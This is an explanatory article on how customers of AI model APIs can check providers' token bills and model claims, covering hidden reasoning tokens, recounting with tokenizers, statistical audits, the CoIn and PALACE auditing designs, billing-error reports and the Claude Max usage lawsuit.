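# How users can verify AI providers' claims about computation they cannot see

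## What a provider reports and what a customer can see

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, mostly run on computers that their users never see. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps a model in data centres and sells access to it over the internet through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send text and get text back. Customers pay for the text the model reads and writes, measured in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. They receive a short set of usage figures with each answer and an invoice later. For most of the computing in between, they have to rely on what the provider reports.

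In September 2024, OpenAI released its o1 models, which wrote out a long chain of reasoning before they answered. OpenAI withheld that text but charged for it as output, as Willison observed in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. Anthropic and Google now do much the same. Researchers have responded with various checks. A customer can run some of them alone at almost no cost, while others need the provider to keep special records or use special chips. What any of them can establish depends first on what information the customer has after making a request.

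### From prompt to usage figures

When a customer sends a model a question, the model's tokenizer, a small program, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with a number from a fixed list. The same word can get different numbers depending on its capitalization and position. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* gives the example of "red", which has one number in lower case after a space, another when capitalized after a space, and a third at the start of a sentence. OpenAI provides its tokenizers for free, so customers can count the tokens in plain text themselves. The model also receives some formatting tokens, which mark each speaker's role and the boundaries between messages, and OpenAI includes these in its count.

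The provider can also put its own instructions, called a system prompt, in front of the customer's text. A company that builds an app on a model usually writes a system prompt that the app's users do not see, and the model's provider may add another. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that the company automatically includes "a specialized system prompt" whenever reasoning is active, but does not give the wording.

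The model then uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to turn the tokens so far into a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Some services return these probabilities as logarithms. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a log probability of about −0.11, and one with a probability of 0.1 has about −2.3. Log probabilities are much more useful than the text alone for telling two models apart, since both models may choose the same word with very different probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers cannot request log probabilities while the model reasons. Customers cannot turn off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra, so they cannot get its log probabilities at all.

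A reasoning model writes hidden reasoning before it answers, trying approaches and checking them. The provider bills for this text but withholds it or shows only a summary. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* puts the amount at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. A setting for reasoning effort, with levels such as low, medium and high, loosely controls how much the model writes. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance, and Google warns that even its lowest level does not guarantee that a model skips the reasoning. The customer can set a hard limit on total output, but if the model reaches that limit while it is still reasoning, OpenAI may charge for the tokens and return no visible answer.

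OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each count the tokens they bill for, and normally report the figures with the answer. OpenAI's sample response lists 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were for reasoning and 162 for everything else. Anthropic's sample lists 348 output tokens, including 312 for thinking. Google reports reasoning tokens in a separate field, `thoughtsTokenCount`.

### A worked bill

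OpenAI charges a separate rate for each category of token and adds up the amounts. Output costs more than input, and input stored from an earlier request costs less than fresh input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices per million tokens of $50 for output, $10 for input and $1 for stored input. A faster mode doubles the price, and a slower batch mode halves it.

At an illustrative price of $30 per million output tokens, ignoring input, an answer of 500 visible tokens costs $0.015. If the model wrote 8,000 hidden tokens first, those cost another $0.24, so about 94% of the $0.255 total pays for text the customer cannot see. If the usage figures had listed 9,000 hidden tokens instead, the customer would have paid three cents more for an otherwise identical response, or $30,000 more over a million such requests.

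It is not unusual for hidden tokens to make up 94% of the output charge. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured four OpenAI reasoning models in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, a position paper on auditing AI services, and found 25 to 46 hidden tokens for every visible one. At those ratios, hidden tokens account for 96 to 98% of the output charge. Those models are now old, and the ratios may not hold for current ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra got stronger results in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens. The ratios will also vary with the task, since a hard proof may need long reasoning but only a one-line answer.

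### Several claims in one invoice

The invoice line gives a model name and a token count. It implies at least five claims that a customer may want to check, and evidence for one can be of very little use in checking the others.

The token count is the most obvious figure a provider reports. Token-count inflation means billing for more tokens than the model needed or generated. A provider could report tokens that the model never generated, which Sun and colleagues call naive inflation. It could also let or make the model write more than the task required, which they call adaptive inflation. The reported count would then be accurate, so a complete recount of the hidden text would detect naive inflation but not adaptive inflation.

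Model substitution means answering with a different model from the one named, or with a cheaper version of it. What a customer can do about it depends on who holds the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many companies, here called hosts, run the same one for customers, so a customer can get a copy and compare. Only the developer and its partners hold the weights of a closed-weight model, so customers have no copy to compare with, whether they buy from the developer or a reseller. Some developers sell named snapshots, which are versions that are supposed to stay fixed. The only snapshot OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra has the same name as the model itself, so customers cannot tell from the name whether the version has changed.

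Quantization reduces a model's precision by storing its numbers with fewer bits, for example 8 instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its output. For an open-weight model, the files that the developer published give a reference point for precision. The provider of a closed model may not state a precision at all. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra lists prices, token limits and supported tools but not precision, so a customer who detected a change in precision would have learned something useful but would not have shown that OpenAI broke a promise.

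Reasoning effort is also a claim to verify, since a customer who pays for long reasoning at a high setting wants to know that the setting took effect. The token count is weak evidence because current models adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the question, so a low count may mean that the question was easy. Google notes that a model can overshoot or undershoot even a numerical budget. Some products add work that is less visible to the customer. In GPT-5.6's pro mode, for example, the model does more work but returns a single final answer.

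Finally, a provider can give the model instructions that the customer does not see. The same weights can behave quite differently under a different system prompt, and the usage figures do not describe the prompt's content. The effort setting is partly such an instruction, since Anthropic writes the chosen level into the prompt.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

According to their current documentation, the three companies charge the output price for all the reasoning a model writes but return none of it in the original wording. They differ in what they offer instead.

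OpenAI sends a summary only to customers who ask for one, and it may require an organisation to verify itself before using summaries with its latest models. OpenAI says on a help page that a short visible answer can use more tokens than its text suggests, which affects the bill.

Anthropic withholds more. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw reasoning, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field unless the customer asks for a summary. A different model writes that summary, so none of its text is output from the model the customer chose. Customers who try to get the model to include its internal reasoning in the answer may get a refusal. The charge is the same under every display setting, and Anthropic warns that the billed token count does not match the visible one.

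For its Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 models, Google returns summaries of the reasoning on request but charges for the full reasoning. Its price list has the clearest label of the three, "Output price (including thinking tokens)".

Some developers choose to withhold their models' reasoning, but many do not. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, notes in *Reasoning Tokens* that most models and providers return their reasoning with the response. In those cases, a customer can at least count the reasoning tokens.

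OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can also give the customer an encrypted copy or representation of the reasoning. The customer's software sends it back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off. Only the provider can decrypt it, so the customer cannot measure how much reasoning it contains. Sun and colleagues welcomed Anthropic's version as a significant advance, but it seems to be of little help in checking a bill.

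A commitment would serve that customer better. It uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always give the same code, altered data give a different one for all practical purposes, and nobody can feasibly recover the data from the code. The provider combines the hidden reasoning with a random number, so that outsiders cannot test guesses, and publishes the hash of the result. This commits the provider to the text without revealing it, and an auditor who later sees the text can tell whether the provider changed it. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the same research group's design for auditing hidden tokens, builds on this idea.

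### Why the reasoning stays hidden, and the case against

The commercial reason for hiding a model's reasoning is to prevent copying. A competitor that collects enough of this reasoning can train its own model to imitate it, a technique called distillation. The raw text may also reveal how a company has its model use tools or divide up a task.

Safety is the other reason developers give, though briefly. Anthropic writes that summaries keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse", and it can encrypt parts of the reasoning for safety. Sun and colleagues write that exposed reasoning could help people find ways around a model's safeguards. They add that raw reasoning is long and full of dead ends, which most users would not want to read.

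Privacy gives providers some reason to hide raw reasoning when several parties share a model. An app's hidden instructions may contain confidential business material, which could appear in raw reasoning shown to the app's users. Customers can also protect their privacy by asking OpenAI not to store their data. The reasoning then passes between OpenAI and the customer in encrypted form, and an auditor months later may find no log at the provider.

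Sun and colleagues give one more reason for hiding the internals, which is that a provider can then replace models, prompts and tools without changing anything the customer sees. Engineers regard this as ordinary good design, but it also allows the hidden model substitution that some customers worry about.

The position paper accepts that providers will not publish their reasoning, and argues from there. Customers pay for operations that they can neither observe nor contest, and the party that reports the quantities also profits from them. Its model of the provider assumes misaligned incentives, "not out of malice". Leaving aside charges for tools, the provider's extra gain in that model is:

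(tokens reported × value per token promised) − (tokens generated × value per token delivered)

An honest provider has a gain of zero here because the formula leaves out ordinary profit. In the worked bill, the 8,500 output tokens are worth $30 per million, so overstating the count by 10% gains the provider about 2.6 cents. Serving a model worth half as much per token, with an honest count, gains about 12.8 cents. The percentages are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests why a customer should not worry about the count alone. Sun and colleagues also consider a downgrade easier to carry out than inflation, because small samples and fixed benchmarks are poor measures of a modern model's quality.

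A customer could try to check a bill by estimating how much the reasoning should have cost. Sun and colleagues tested a crude version of this using DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning is public. They trained small neural networks to predict the length of its reasoning from the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The predictions came within 25% of the true length in only 20 to 29% of cases, depending on the subject. A predictor that uses the text itself would have more information and might do better, but these results make it hard to call any single bill unreasonable from its size alone.

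The paper's weak point is that it documents no provider that inflated a count. It argues from incentives and opacity, which is enough to justify wanting a check but doesn't show how often a check would find an inflated count.

### Deceit, error and disclosed policy

A customer's own figures may differ from the provider's for several reasons, most of them mundane. Policies the provider has disclosed probably explain the largest share of mismatches. For example, a customer who compares the word count of a summary with the bill will find a large gap, as Anthropic's documentation predicts. Formatting tokens add a little to the input. Output can also include other tokens that the customer never sees, according to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*.

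Providers can also misreport usage by mistake, and the mistakes need not favour them. In *Batch Prediction*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reported that the usage data left out the reasoning count, although the response contained a sign that the model had reasoned. The same software received the count correctly from two older Gemini models. The user complained about losing track of costs, and nothing in the complaint suggests an intent to overcharge.

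*Token usage/billing way higher than what the API reports*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes an unresolved discrepancy. A customer found more tokens on the billing dashboard than in the results of a batch job. According to the customer, support staff offered retries and system overhead as possible explanations. The dashboard showed no retries, and the discrepancy did not appear when the customer switched to another way of sending requests. The cause could be a policy that OpenAI had not explained well or a fault in its accounting, but the customer could not tell which.

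Deceit differs from both in intent, which no measurement of tokens or text can detect. A check can establish that the figures do not match or that a different model probably answered. An accusation of deceit also requires the provider's records, its published terms or an admission. The quality of a statistical test depends on both its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an honest provider, and its power, which is how often it catches a real substitution. A test with high power but a high false-alarm rate would mostly flag honest providers with complicated billing.

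### The kinds of check and the access they need

The published checks differ most in how much they require from the provider. Customers can run those in the upper rows of the table with little more than an account and some time. The last two rely on technical guarantees. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. A trusted execution environment is a part of a chip that isolates a program and its data from the machine's operator. Attestation is a statement, signed by that hardware, identifying the software it loaded.

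| Kind of check | Claims it bears on | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting visible text and comparing usage figures with the invoice | Visible tokens; the arithmetic of the bill | The customer's own records and the model's tokenizer |
| Auditing hidden reasoning | Number of hidden tokens; whether they served the answer | Usage figures and sample data for an estimate; the provider's commitments and a trusted auditor for more |
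| Testing a host statistically | Model and precision | Repeated requests and a trusted copy of the open weights |
| Testing a closed-weight model by its behaviour | Model; changes over time | Repeated requests and reference answers, from the developer or from earlier dates |
| Re-running the computation | Model, precision and settings | The weights, the exact input and a record of the output |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the committed weights produced the answer | The provider's cooperation, a commitment to the weights and extra computing |
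| Hardware attestation | Which software, and in some designs which model, the machine loaded | A provider that runs the model in a trusted execution environment |

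## Checking a bill against your own records

Customers can check part of a bill without the provider's help. They need the usage figures for each request, a record of the text they sent and received, and the model's tokenizer. Some companies with large AI bills now pay auditors to run similar checks. These checks can verify the bill's arithmetic and the token counts for visible text, but not the amount of hidden reasoning.

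### Logging, recounting and reconciling

The customer first logs the usage figures for every call, the time, the model's name, and the text sent and received. The log should also include failed calls and automatic retries, since the provider may charge for them.

To check an invoice, the customer adds up the logged tokens in each category, multiplies each total by the agreed price and compares the result with the charge. A difference may come from a wrong rate, a duplicate charge or a call missing from the log. But the customer cannot detect a faulty token count this way, because the provider supplied both the usage figures and the invoice.

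To check the count itself, the customer runs the saved text through the tokenizer. In OpenAI's sample response, a recount could test at most 162 of the 1,186 output tokens, or about 14%. Input is easier, although formatting tokens and instructions added by the provider can make the reported figure higher than the recount. The customer can then isolate whatever the recount does not explain:

remainder = total tokens reported − input tokens recounted − visible output tokens recounted

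For a reasoning model, most of the remainder is usually hidden reasoning. The formula estimates its size but cannot prove that the model generated it.

### What coding agents' logs contain

Coding agents are programs that have a model read files, run commands and edit code. They are harder to audit than a chatbot because they call the model many times for one task. After each command, the agent normally sends the model the result and the earlier conversation, so the same text counts as input again with each call.

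Suppose an agent begins with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, each step adds another 2,000, and each call resends everything so far. Over 20 calls, the model reads 580,000 input tokens, although the last call contains only 48,000. A customer who counted each message once would expect to be billed for about a twelfth of the input that the provider correctly reported.

The provider's split between fresh and stored input matters as much as the total. GPT-6 Astra's listed prices are $10 per million tokens for fresh input and $1 for stored input. Those 580,000 tokens cost $5.80 if the provider treats them all as fresh, or about $1.01 if it charges the lower price for everything the model has already read. The customer can calculate both figures but often cannot tell which text the provider had stored.

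Codex and Claude Code, the coding agents of OpenAI and Anthropic, save session logs on the user's own computer. The logs contain the user's prompts, the model's replies, the commands it called for and their results. A customer who puts these in order and adds the repeated text for each call can get much closer to the provider's input figure than by counting only the visible conversation. Project instructions that the agent loads at the start also count but are easy to overlook.

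The logs leave out any instructions that the provider adds on its own servers, and they may contain only a summary of the reasoning or none of it. Token counts are also only approximate if a customer uses OpenAI's public tokenizer on text from another company's model.

### A gap in Gemini's totals

Sometimes the usage figures themselves reveal that something is missing. Van der Straeten, in *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, described sending Gemini 3 Flash a single image and a short request to transcribe it. The request went through an outdated software library, which returned 1,107 prompt tokens, 1,193 answer tokens and a total of 4,598. The first two figures do not add up to the third:

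4,598 − 1,107 − 1,193 = 2,298

Van der Straeten believed that the missing 2,298 were reasoning tokens, for which the old library had no separate field. This is plausible because Google's current interface reports them separately. With longer prompts, the gap grew to between 5,800 and 15,000 tokens per call, and one call returned no visible text but used 6,109 hidden tokens. Setting the reasoning budget to zero made no difference.

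Van der Straeten estimated from the visible tokens that the call should have cost about $0.001, but the account's charges rose by about $0.05. Hidden reasoning explains only a small part of that increase. It roughly tripled the output, from 1,193 tokens to 3,491, so at the normal output price it should have raised the cost to $0.003 at most. The estimate may have been too low, or the account may have registered another charge at the same time. A balance shown in whole cents is also a crude measure of what a single call costs, and a comparison over several hundred calls would have been more informative.

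The only reply in the thread was apparently from a Google employee, who asked for the project number to be sent in a private message. Van der Straeten offered logs and code to reproduce the problem. Nobody in the thread explained the charge or answered the question of which rate applies to the hidden tokens.

### Why visible text may not have one correct count

Even a complete recount of visible text can differ from an honest provider's token count. A tokenizer splits a given text in one standard way, but a model generates tokens one at a time and can produce the same text with a different split. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the word "Damascus". A model might write it as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge the customer twice as much for the same visible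 word.

A provider that charges by the token has an incentive to report a split with more tokens. Competition can strengthen this incentive, because a provider that overstates its token counts can advertise a lower price per token than an honest rival and still earn as much from each answer.

Providers could disclose the probability of each token along with the text, so that customers could challenge an implausible split. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. However, a dishonest provider does not need the longest split. In their experiments with a small Llama model, it could still overcharge by up to 11.2%, 1.8% or 0.28%, depending on how strictly the service excluded unlikely tokens. These figures come from settings that make a model's output unusually varied, and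 the paper does not show that any company has overcharged this way.

The authors' preferred remedy is to charge by the character. They prove that if a price is the sum of the prices of its parts, the provider gains nothing from misreporting the split only when each character has a fixed price. If all characters cost the same, the rule is simply:

price = number of characters × price per character

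A provider that switches to charging per character can keep its average profit margin by multiplying its old price per token by the average number of tokens per character in its output. For example, at $30 per million tokens and an average of four characters per token, the new price would be $7.50 per million characters. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it would cost $0.00006 however the provider split it into tokens. Under the old price, it would cost $0.00006 as two tokens and $0.00012 as four.

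The drawback for the provider is that its margin now varies from one answer to the next. Text with few characters per token takes more computation for the same revenue, which could make some languages less profitable to serve. In tests on 600 prompts in several languages, the conversion kept the average margin close to its old level, but the margin on individual answers was sometimes higher and sometimes lower.

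If providers charged by the character, customers could check the charge for a visible answer by counting its characters, without relying on the provider's report. This would help much less with hidden reasoning, where customers can't count characters or tokens. Providers could also still profit from a model that writes more than it needs to.

### A statistical test for misreported tokens

If providers keep charging by the token, an auditor can look for a pattern across many answers. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) presents a test for a trusted third party who can see the model's probabilities for each next token.

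The auditor sends the provider a prompt and receives an answer with its reported tokens. The auditor then estimates how many tokens the model would use, on average, to write exactly that text. To do this, the auditor has the model write the text again several times, ruling out any token that would lead to different wording. This restriction distorts the probabilities somewhat, so the auditor weights each attempt to correct for it. The evidence from that answer, *E*, is the reported token count minus the estimate.

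A single answer proves little, since an honest model will sometimes use an unusually long split. The auditor therefore keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × *E*)

The number λ sets how sensitive the test is. If λ is close to zero, the score barely changes. A high λ catches misreporting sooner but increases the risk of accusing an honest provider. The auditor flags the provider when the score exceeds 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, so a 5% rate gives a threshold of 20.

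The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and cannot go into debt. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the game is fair, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The auditor can therefore check the score after every answer, for any number of answers, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%. If the provider adds tokens, the score tends to grow. With λ at 0.05 and a steady excess of one token per answer, it would pass 20 at the 62nd answer.

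In experiments with Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the test detected several kinds of misreporting within about 70 answers, with a false alarm rate below 5%. A provider that adds very few tokens takes longer to catch but does less harm. Artola Velasco and colleagues found that the test performs similarly when the auditor has only approximate probabilities.

The main obstacle is getting the model's probabilities. An auditor can calculate them from a downloaded copy of an open-weight model, but the developer has to supply them for a closed one. The authors suggest that regulation could require this, and point to a provision of the EU's AI Act that lets authorities inspect the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have proved insufficient. The test also starts from the text of the answer, so it can't be used to check reasoning that the provider withholds.

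### How common are billing errors?

In 2026, press reports said that Vaudit, a start-up that audits companies' bills, had estimated overcharges by AI providers at $1.7 million. Outlook Business, summarising a report by The Information, wrote that Vaudit had reviewed $34 million in invoices from 60 companies between March and June. Most of the problems involved Claude Code, though Vaudit also flagged OpenAI bills.

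Vaudit's *AI Billing Reconciliation* (2026), an interview with the company's head of product, describes how Vaudit checks bills. The company takes the record of each request from the customer's own systems and recounts the text with the vendor's tokenizer. It then compares the result with the vendor's billing data and the prices in the customer's contract. A customer can do the same reconciliation alone, but Vaudit also has a list of more than thirty known kinds of error to look for. These include stored input charged as new, full charges for answers that stopped partway, and bills that name a different model from the one used.

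The $1.7 million is 5% of the spending reviewed, but that rate is not a reliable estimate for AI bills in general. The 60 companies were Vaudit's customers, and firms that suspect a problem are probably more likely to hire an auditor. Vaudit also has a financial interest in finding errors, since its fee is 30% of the money it recovers.

It is also unclear how much of the estimated total the providers charged incorrectly. Outlook Business attributed the overbilling to agents that kept retrying failed tasks without the customer's knowledge. Vaudit lists such retries among its findings, but accepts that the provider did the work and does not file claims for them. If the estimate includes these retries, part of it is waste caused by the customer's software.

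Anthropic and OpenAI denied that billing errors were occurring and said they had seen no evidence for the claims. But they and other providers reimbursed about 80% of the fees customers contested, according to Outlook Business. The refunds suggest that many complaints had some merit, though a company may refund a good customer to keep their business. The 80% applies only to contested fees, so it does not confirm 80% of the $1.7 million.

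Individual errors can be very large. Vaudit cites a developer whose $50 test on Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to several companies' models, produced a $58,000 bill in March 2026. Amazon corrected it after the developer supplied usage data. Sohail (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Terrifying Billing Glitch Charged A Software Developer $16.6 Million* that Anthropic billed a software developer $16.6 million in July while the developer's dashboard showed $0.00. Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system and said it had not taken the money, according to the Chinese-language report IT之家's *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026).

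An error of a few percent is much harder to notice than a charge of that size. Whether a customer gets the money back depends largely on the records. Vaudit finds that providers usually refund a charge quickly when their own data contradict it, for example when the rate differs from the contract.

### The dispute over Claude Max

Good records help less when the user and the provider disagree about what the provider promised. In June 2026, two subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's more expensive subscription tier, filed a proposed class action over the amount of use they received. They pay a fixed monthly fee, so the dispute is about usage limits rather than a bill for tokens.

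Anthropic advertised its two Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan. Pro costs $17 to $20 a month, and the Max plans cost $100 and $200. The multiples are accurate for each five-hour session, but subscribers also have a weekly limit, which does not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for Sonnet 4, the $100 plan gave 3.5 times Pro's weekly use and the $200 plan gave six times. On those figures, a subscriber to the $200 plan would pay ten times the $20 Pro price for six times the weekly use. One plaintiff, Karl Kahn, alleged that a single session at full use could consume 15% of the weekly allowance, so seven would exhaust it.

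Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the subscribers had ignored the actual wording of its promises. Law360 summed up this defence in its headline, *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. The company said that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session, and that its website disclosed both the session and weekly limits.

On 6 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the main part of the case to proceed. Tse reasoned that customers who pay monthly could plausibly expect five or 20 times as much use per month (*ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, published by Justia). The explanation that the multiples applied per session was two links away from the main sales pages (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*).

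The ruling does not establish that Anthropic misled anyone, because at this stage a court takes the plaintiffs' factual claims as true and asks whether they could support a case. The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation to proceed, along with a claim by the other plaintiff, Solomon Smith, under a California consumer law. The judge dismissed claims under two other state laws on unfair practices and false advertising, and rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. The judge also dismissed Kahn's claim under the consumer law because the complaint did not show that Kahn used Claude for personal rather than commercial purposes. The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims.

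## Auditing reasoning tokens that are never shown

A customer can subtract the visible tokens from a bill to find how many hidden tokens were charged, but cannot recount them. A research group at the University of Maryland has published two designs for checking that number. In CoIn, from May 2025, the provider commits to fingerprints of the hidden tokens, and an auditor inspects a few of them. PALACE, from August 2025, predicts the length of the hidden reasoning from the question and the answer, so nobody has to inspect the reasoning behind a particular bill.

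### How CoIn commits a provider to its tokens

CoIn involves a customer, a provider and an auditor whom both trust. The auditor can see the prompt, the answer and the token counts on the bill, but not the hidden reasoning.

The provider first divides the reasoning into blocks (256 tokens each in the main experiments). It then runs each block, and each token on its own, through an embedding model, a small neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. The auditor chooses the embedding model, so the provider cannot substitute a more convenient one. Each token's fingerprint is its own embedding joined to its block's embedding. In the experiments, an embedding had 384 numbers, so a fingerprint had 768.

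The provider then commits to all the fingerprints at once with a Merkle tree, a structure named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle. Suppose the reasoning had only four tokens, with fingerprints *f1* to *f4*. Writing H for the hash function and a comma for joining two items, the provider computes:

- *h1* = H(*f1*), *h2* = H(*f2*), *h3* = H(*f3*), *h4* = H(*f4*)
- *h12* = H(*h1*, *h2*) and *h34* = H(*h3*, *h4*)
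- root = H(*h12*, *h34*)

The auditor receives only the root, a single short code. To inspect the third token, the auditor asks for *f3*, and the provider sends it along with *h4* and *h12*. The auditor hashes *f3* to get *h3*, combines that with *h4* to get *h34*, and combines *h12* with *h34* to get a root. If this matches the root received earlier, *f3* was in the third position when the provider made the commitment, because a different fingerprint would have changed *h3*, *h34* and the root. The auditor learns almost nothing about the other three tokens beyond what the shared block embedding reveals.

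The proofs stay short as the tree grows, because doubling the number of tokens adds only one hash to each. For the 8,000 hidden tokens in the worked bill, the provider would pad the tree to 8,192 leaves, the next power of two, and each proof would need 13 hashes. Sun and colleagues found that the time to build a tree grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text. They expect the added computation to be close to negligible, since the servers that run language models usually have spare processor capacity.

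The tree makes it risky for a provider to report tokens that do not exist. A provider that committed to 8,000 tokens but billed for 9,000 would have no valid fingerprints for the extra 1,000, and would fail the audit if the auditor asked for one of them. But a provider could add filler unrelated to the answer before building the tree, and those tokens would have valid fingerprints.

### Testing for filler

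To look for filler, CoIn uses two small classifiers that its designers call matching heads. One compares the sampled tokens with the block they came from, and the other compares the block with the final answer. Each classifier receives a pair of embeddings, *a* and *b*, together with some simple combinations of them. One of these is their cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ × ‖*b*‖)

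The cosine similarity equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The classifier scores from 0 to 1 how likely the two pieces of text are to belong together. Sun and colleagues trained the classifiers on genuine reasoning mixed with examples they padded themselves.

An audit starts when a customer doubts a particular bill. By default, the auditor opens a random 30% of the blocks and a tenth of the tokens in each. In the 8,000-token example, that is about ten of the 32 blocks and about 260 tokens in total. The auditor checks the Merkle proofs and then uses the scores to decide whether the answer passes. Either the average score from each classifier must exceed a threshold, or another small neural network produces the verdict from all the scores together.

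If the answer fails, the auditor opens another random block and tries again, until the answer passes or no blocks remain. CoIn flags the provider only when every attempt fails, and the customer can then ask to see the original reasoning. The retries protect honest providers from an unlucky sample, but they also give a padded answer more chances to pass.

### What CoIn detected

Researchers need reasoning they can read to test such an audit, so Sun and colleagues used text from DeepSeek-R1. They used five datasets covering medicine, code, general questions and mathematics, including one mathematics set they kept out of the training data. They padded the reasoning in five ways, from random tokens to text that resembled the original.

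With the neural network as judge, the audit's highest average detection rate was 94.7%, for answers with three forged tokens for every genuine one. Padding at that level would quadruple the charge for hidden reasoning. The audit caught about 84% of answers at that level when they used the kind of padding that was hardest to detect. When only a tenth of the tokens were forged, detection fell to 40.1%.

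Sun and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but argue that a provider has less reason to cheat when the gain is small. That argument is not very convincing for a company with many customers. At $30 per million tokens, a million requests with 8,000 hidden tokens each cost $240,000, and billing for 10% more tokens would bring in another $24,000 from those requests alone. A customer could audit many answers and check how often they fail. A 40% failure rate would stand out if honest answers rarely failed, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

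The classifier that compared blocks with answers misjudged genuine, unpadded reasoning 12.1% of the time, and the one that compared tokens with blocks did so 17.1% of the time. These are not false-alarm rates for the whole audit, which combines scores from several blocks and allows further attempts. The simple rule flagged fewer honest providers than the neural network did, but it also missed more padding.

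Some of these mistakes may be unavoidable. When the researchers gave a large language model the original text of the blocks that the block-to-answer classifier had misjudged, it also rejected 36.7% of the genuine ones. Reasoning models often try an approach and abandon it, so real reasoning can have little to do with the final answer. An honest provider whose model explores many dead ends could therefore look worse than one whose model goes straight to the solution.

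A false alarm harms the provider, because CoIn's next step is to disclose the text that the audit was supposed to protect. Even a successful audit reveals a little of that text. With the simple rule, audits of honest answers opened an average of 38% of the blocks and under 4% of the tokens. Larger blocks needed fewer rounds but exposed more, with 49% of the blocks opened when each held 1,024 tokens.

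Sun and colleagues tested how much a dishonest auditor could learn by having a language model reconstruct hidden blocks from the exposed material for 100 mathematics problems. The reconstructions shared very little wording with the originals, scoring 0.04 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures matching phrases. But they scored 0.83 on BERTScore, which compares meaning, and the researchers concluded that the core meaning had survived. The leak may be smaller than that score suggests, because BERTScore can be high even for loosely related texts. A provider that worries about imitation would still need to trust the auditor.

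### How PALACE predicts a length

Three months later, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) argued in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* that CoIn would be hard to deploy because the provider has to build hash trees on its servers and answer the auditor's requests. They also wrote that such cryptographic checks offer little assurance while the provider controls everything from the model to the records.

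PALACE estimates the number of hidden reasoning tokens by giving a language model the text of the prompt and answer as well as their lengths. Estimates based only on the lengths are unreliable because a difficult question usually takes more reasoning than an easy one of the same length.

The provider first releases a sample of prompts with the model's complete reasoning and answers. The auditor uses it to train a small language model, with one to three billion parameters in the experiments, to estimate how many reasoning tokens lie between a prompt and its answer. A round of general training comes first. The auditor then trains a separate add-on for each subject, such as mathematics or coding, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a numerical reward. For each example, the model makes several predictions, and each one earns:

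reward = 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length

The reward cannot fall below zero. If the true length is 8,000 tokens, a prediction of 6,000 gets a reward of 0.75, and a prediction of 16,000 or more gets 0. Training increases the likelihood of predictions whose reward is above their group's average.

To audit a bill, the customer submits the prompt, the answer and the request settings. A small classifier identifies the subject and loads the matching add-on for the auditing model. This model writes out its reasoning about the difficulty of the task, then estimates the number of reasoning tokens. The auditor flags the bill if the reported count falls outside a margin around that estimate.

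### The smallest overcharge PALACE could flag

Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and from a smaller model trained to imitate it. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. The table gives the results for the version built on Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model.

| Subject | Predictions within 33% | Average error on one answer | Error in the total over all answers |
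|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

These errors are large for a single bill. Suppose PALACE predicts 8,000 hidden tokens and the auditor allows 33% either way. Any count up to 10,640 would pass, so a customer whose answer took 8,000 tokens could pay a third too much without a warning. A narrower margin would flag more honest bills, and too many already fail. In mathematics, the prediction missed the true length by more than 33% in about 38% of cases, although some of those misses were overestimates and would not suggest an overcharge.

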